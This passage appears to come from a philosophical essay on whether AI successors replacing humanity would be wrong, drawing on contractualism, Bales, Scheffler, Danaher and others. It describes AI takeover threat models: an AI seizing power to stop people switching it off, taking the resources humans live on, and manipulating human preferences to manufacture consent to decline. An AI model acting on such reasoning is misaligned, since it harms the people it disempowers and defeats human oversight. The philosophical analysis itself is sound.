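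Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The paper considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that only the last two count for a contractualist. Successors could address the two excluded reasons by living good lives and keeping a civilisation going. They could perhaps ease the trauma too, since people might take comfort in knowing that something would continue, but they could not make up for the deaths.

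Consent would remove much of the objection, but nobody can give it on behalf of everyone. If 99.9% of the world's 8.3 billion people voted to let machines kill them all, 8.3 million would still die against their will, and young children could not give meaningful consent. Governments also overrule people who vote against a decision, but those people normally survive and can try to reverse it.

Replacement can also wrong people without killing them. Machines that took over the farmland would leave its owners alive but dependent. A ban on having children would deprive many people of something they want more than almost anything else.

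### Three routes to replacement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation.

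Bales mostly sets aside how bad these losses would be, and he does not discuss extinction in detail. He also assumes that the AI systems don't care whether humans flourish. Such successors could live well, because a being can have an excellent life and still treat others badly.

The objections apply to the three main routes as follows.

| Objection | Violent takeover | Gradual loss of power | Voluntary decline |
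|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | Applies to nearly everyone | Applies if people lose what they need to live | Does not apply |
| Domination | Applies until the last people die | May apply | Applies only if someone uses pressure |
| Incapacitation | Applies | May apply later | May affect the last generations |
| Disenfranchisement | Applies | Applies | Applies by choice |
| Lack of consent | Applies | Applies to the overall result | Applies to anyone pressed into joining |
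| Loss of human projects | Applies | Applies if humanity ends | Applies |

In a violent takeover, an AI might first seize power over people to use their labour or stop them from switching it off. Bales points out that this requires an AI strong enough to control us but weak enough to benefit from our work or be threatened by our resistance. A much stronger AI would have little reason to rule us, but it could still take the resources we live on.

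How much an AI took would depend on its goals. Bales thinks incapacitation is most plausible if AI systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales, but he considers it an open question whether they will. An AI with such goals would have good reason to build something that lasts for millions of years and spreads through the galaxy, but it would also have the most reason to take everything for itself. Many of the successors that would best support premise 3, that replacement lengthens the future, may therefore be the ones most likely to harm us during the transition.

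Trade could be safer for an AI than force and use fewer resources, because, as Bales notes, people would fight back, perhaps in alliance with other AI systems. But humans could still lose power through economic pressure or manipulation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose it gradually, and through disruption by fairly simple AI, without any AI gaining control. The paper also summarises earlier work by Kulveit and others on how the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want.

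Replacement by this route might have no identifiable culprit. A company automates a factory, a ministry hands its planning to software, and a couple who can no longer earn a living decide not to have a child. The people making each decision could consent to it, but nobody would have agreed to the end of humanity, and there would be no obvious moment to refuse it.

Bales describes a milder outcome, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would have no say in most of what happened, though they could still have good lives. He leaves open whether we should call this disempowerment. This outcome would provide nearly all the machine civilisation that an advocate of replacement could want, without requiring human extinction.

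Voluntary decline avoids most objections based on harm. Shiller's version, in which people choose artificial children or much smaller families, involves no killing. But extinction is hard to reach by consent alone. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to survive may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000. If only one person in 100,000 refused, 83,000 people would remain. If they could find one another and enough of their descendants also wanted children, humanity would continue. Advocates of extinction would then have to pressure these people to achieve it, and the decline would no longer be voluntary.

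Everyone else's agreement might also count for less than it seemed to. Bales mentions that AI systems could shape people's preferences and beliefs to serve the systems' own ends. People's choice could still be their own if an AI persuaded them with sound arguments, but an AI that had spent decades making family life seem tedious would have manufactured their consent. They might not be able to tell which had happened.

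The last human generations would face hardship. Torres notes that people often comfort each other in a crisis by saying that it isn't the end of the world, which these generations could no longer truthfully say. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children, accepts that the final generation might be so miserable that creating some new people to ease the decline could be justified. Successors could help by growing food, nursing the old and keeping them company. If they helped enough and nobody was pressured, contractualists would have little left to object to.

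### May humans prefer their own kind?

Someone might oppose even a painless and voluntary replacement because they want humanity to survive. Larry Page called this attitude speciesism when he argued with Elon Musk. Speciesism is usually defined as giving a being's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species, and people who use the word often compare it to racism. If the successors can suffer, ignoring their pain because they are machines would be speciesist in this sense.

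But a person can prefer humanity's survival without thinking that machines matter less. Parents spend their savings on their own child's education because of their relationship with that child, not because they think other children's education is less important. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial in this way, and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, similarly thinks it reasonable to want people to come after us who will remember us and our work, just as people have children partly to leave behind something they value.

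This seems a good reply to the charge of speciesism, but it has limits. Parents may feed their own child first but may not steal another child's dinner. Similarly, attachment to humanity could justify declining to build successors, but not enslaving conscious machines or destroying peaceful ones that already exist.

If we compare attachment to humanity with attachment to family, it matters what the attachment is based on. A preference for humans based only on biology is hard to distinguish from a preference for one's own race. Shared history, affection and common projects are easier to defend as a basis, but machines might come to share those too. Moravec and Sutton already speak of AI as our children. Someone who had raised an artificial child could have reasons of personal attachment to want machines to flourish, and might feel closer to that child than to humans living 100,000 years from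 now.

It is also unclear how large a difference in well-being partiality can outweigh. If we counted human well-being ten times as heavily as that of machines, a human future worth 1,000 would count for 10,000 and beat a machine future worth 8,000. But a weight that modest wouldn't be enough against the 10^38 minds in Bostrom's calculation. A defender of partiality could instead treat it as a permission to favour humans, which applies however large the numbers get. Most people think parents may keep their child even if giving the child up would allow a thousand happier children to be born. Humans would then be free to decline replacement however good the successors' lives would be, but also free to accept it.

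Handfield thinks the impartial reasons will eventually stop favouring humanity's survival and start to favour hastening our end. Our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between a partial duty to live on and an impartial duty to let the species die out.

### What would end with humanity?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that our lives depend on future people more than we realise. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* describes the two thought experiments behind this claim. In the first, you live a normal lifespan but know that a disaster will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. In the second, nobody dies early, but everyone is infertile, so the people now alive will be the last.

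Scheffler expects that in both cases many of our projects would come to seem pointless and many people would despair. There would be little reason to spend decades looking for a cure for cancer if nobody would be left to need it. In the infertility case everyone can live out a full life, so the deaths of people we love can't be the only thing that upsets us. Scheffler calls the survival of others after our death the "afterlife", in a non-religious sense.

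Voluntary replacement is like the infertility case, except that machines carry on afterwards. Whether the machines could prevent the despair would depend on what a person was working on. A cancer researcher's work would lose its purpose however happily the machines lived, because machines don't get cancer, but a mathematician's work might keep its purpose if the machines were interested in mathematics. Scheffler thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. He mentions close friendships and warm family celebrations among the things that would end with us, and machines would not be continuing our friendships even if they had their own.

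*Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that humanity's extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. Torres quotes I. F. Clarke, who in 1971 listed world peace and the brotherhood of man among humanity's unfinished tasks. Successors might finish physics for us, but if humans died out without ever living in peace, peace among machines would not complete that task.

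These losses matter mainly because people care about them. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers a different reason to keep humanity going, namely that it has final value (it is valuable for its own sake). On this view, we should respond to that value by sustaining humanity, whether or not this produces the largest number of happy lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, places Frick among those who want to conserve valuable things that already exist. A person who values a medieval cathedral in this way would not agree to demolish it to make way for a better building. Similarly, the successors' civilisation might be as valuable as ours without being a reason to give ours up.

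However, this objection counts against replacement only if final value belongs to something that machines could not inherit, which depends on what we mean by humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick asks what humanity's survival would consist in but gives no positive answer. Successors can't provide it if it means the survival of our species, though perhaps they can if it means that reasoning, morality and art continue. In a paper abstract posted by Queen's University, Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why human extinction is bad. If that were the whole explanation, replacement by rational machines would preserve what mattered.

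Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that views like Frick's inevitably conflict with the welfare of future lives, and that their defenders cannot plausibly resolve the conflict. For example, suppose the successors would be much happier than future humans. If humanity's final value is limited, a large enough gain in happiness will outweigh it. If no gain can outweigh it, we should apparently keep humanity going even when future humans would be miserable and the successors would be blissful. Fanciullo prefers to base our reasons to prevent extinction on future welfare alone. That removes the conflict, but it also implies that nothing is wrong with painlessly replacing humans with happier machines. Many people may find that harder to accept than an unclear trade-off between happiness and other values, which we live with all the time.

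Humanity will end at some time, and Lenman argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when. If he is right, this weakens Frick's objection, but it weakens the argument for replacement at least as much. If it doesn't matter impersonally whether intelligent life ends in a thousand years or a million, the extra time that machines might provide is not an impersonal benefit. Only personal and local concerns remain, and most people's concerns of that kind are about other humans.

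### Could artificial offspring take our place in the chain?

Danaher accepts Scheffler's view that our lives get meaning from those who come after us, but denies that they must be human. He argues that we have reason to create artificial offspring, beings that we construct and that resemble us in the right ways. Unlike many writers who welcome AI successors, he relies on the claim that they would lengthen the future. Like Garrett, he thinks machines are well suited to space travel, so they would have a better chance than our biological descendants of continuing our projects.

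This durability also helps Danaher with an objection from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. If each generation needs the next one to give its life meaning, Scheffler's view seems to require an endless supply of generations. Danaher thinks the comparison may be flawed, but that favouring descendants who could last longer would be prudent.

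He requires the offspring to perceive the world much as we do, share our basic values and care about similar projects. He says it is "very important" that they are not drastically different from us, with abilities only within or slightly above the human range, because otherwise they might stop caring about what we care about. This excludes a superintelligence with its own interests, however happy it is. It may also exclude the distant descendants of suitable offspring, who could lose interest in our projects over millions of years.

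The features that make the offspring durable might also change their values. Scheffler thinks many human values depend on our vulnerability. Danaher replies that the offspring could still suffer accidents, attacks and power failures, and that the search for knowledge, the creation of art and the relief of suffering don't require a biological body. Danaher's reply is convincing for knowledge but less so for the care of children or the sick, which would change a great deal among beings that start life as adults and rarely fall ill.

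Danaher repeats the first thought experiment with artificial offspring to show that they could take our place. In this version, the next generation consists entirely of robots who share our hopes and values, and a disaster will destroy them 30 days after your death. He expects us to feel about as much despair as in the original case. But this tests only whether it would be bad to lose the robots when there is nobody else. A person with one surviving grandchild would be devastated to lose that grandchild, but this wouldn't mean that the grandchildren who had already died were replaceable. A better test would compare a future in which humans continue with one in which only the robots do. Someone could be relieved that the robots existed and still think the second future contained a great loss.

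Danaher's conclusion does not require replacement. He describes two parallel tracks, one biological and one artificial, and explicitly denies that we should close the biological one. If the biological track had a 60% chance of reaching some distant date and the artificial track an independent 80% chance, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would reach it, and closing the biological track would reduce this to 80%. The chances would not be fully independent, since the machines might endanger the humans, but that is a reason to build the machines carefully.

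He also stresses that the point of creating artificial offspring is to make our lives more meaningful now. A violent takeover by those offspring would kill the people whose lives they were meant to improve. The argument is most useful if humans are dying out for some other reason, because successors who carried on familiar projects could reassure the last people that their work had not been wasted.

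### What if replacement is a mistake?

Deciding against replacement usually leaves us free to choose it later, but after replacement there may be nobody left to change course if it was a mistake. Successors might recreate our species from stored DNA, but only if they wanted to, and they could not bring back the people who died or undo the break in family lines.

The routes to replacement also differ in how soon they become irreversible. A violent takeover might be irreversible within days, and a gradual loss of power could become irreversible before anyone noticed. Voluntary decline would give people much longer to reconsider. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the population would take about 18 generations, or more than 500 years, to fall from 8.3 billion to below 40,000.

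Waiting still carries the risk, about 1 in 15 per century on Ord's figures, that something other than AI ends civilisation first. Suppose the human future is worth 1, and replacement would be worth 2 if it went well and 0 if it went badly, for instance because the successors lived happily but died out within a few years. Suppose also that we could find out which with a century of research. If p is the probability that replacement would go well, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 2p. If we wait and civilisation survives the century, we can choose replacement if it would go well and keep the human future if it would not, so waiting has an expected value of 14/15 × (1 + p).

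| Probability that replacement goes well | Value of replacement now | Value of waiting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| 87.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 1.82 |

On these invented values, someone would have to be more than 87.5% confident to replace humanity now. The threshold would be lower if the research might fail, and if we learned nothing from it, we would have taken the 1 in 15 risk for no benefit. But the threshold would be higher if we also counted the harm to people who did not consent.

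People alive now would lose nothing from this delay. Barnett estimates the deaths that slower AI progress would cause by delaying medical technology, but humans aided by AI could have that medicine without being replaced.

However, waiting does not always keep both options open. A careless company might build a worse successor first, or a world government might permanently ban artificial minds. If nobody could stop the company, creating a better successor early might be less bad. Otherwise, the natural response is to restrain the company and avoid permanent bans, neither of which requires ending humanity.

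Even adding artificial offspring to a human population would be partly irreversible. Once conscious machines existed, switching them off could be murder, and they might be entitled to a say in how society was run. If they outnumbered us ten to one and everyone had a vote, humans would have about 9% of the votes. Bales observes that this loss of political power might be just once such a society existed, but that it doesn't follow that we should regard it as desirable when deciding whether to create the machines. People who want AI systems to live alongside humanity would therefore need to settle how the two would share power while humans can still refuse to build them.
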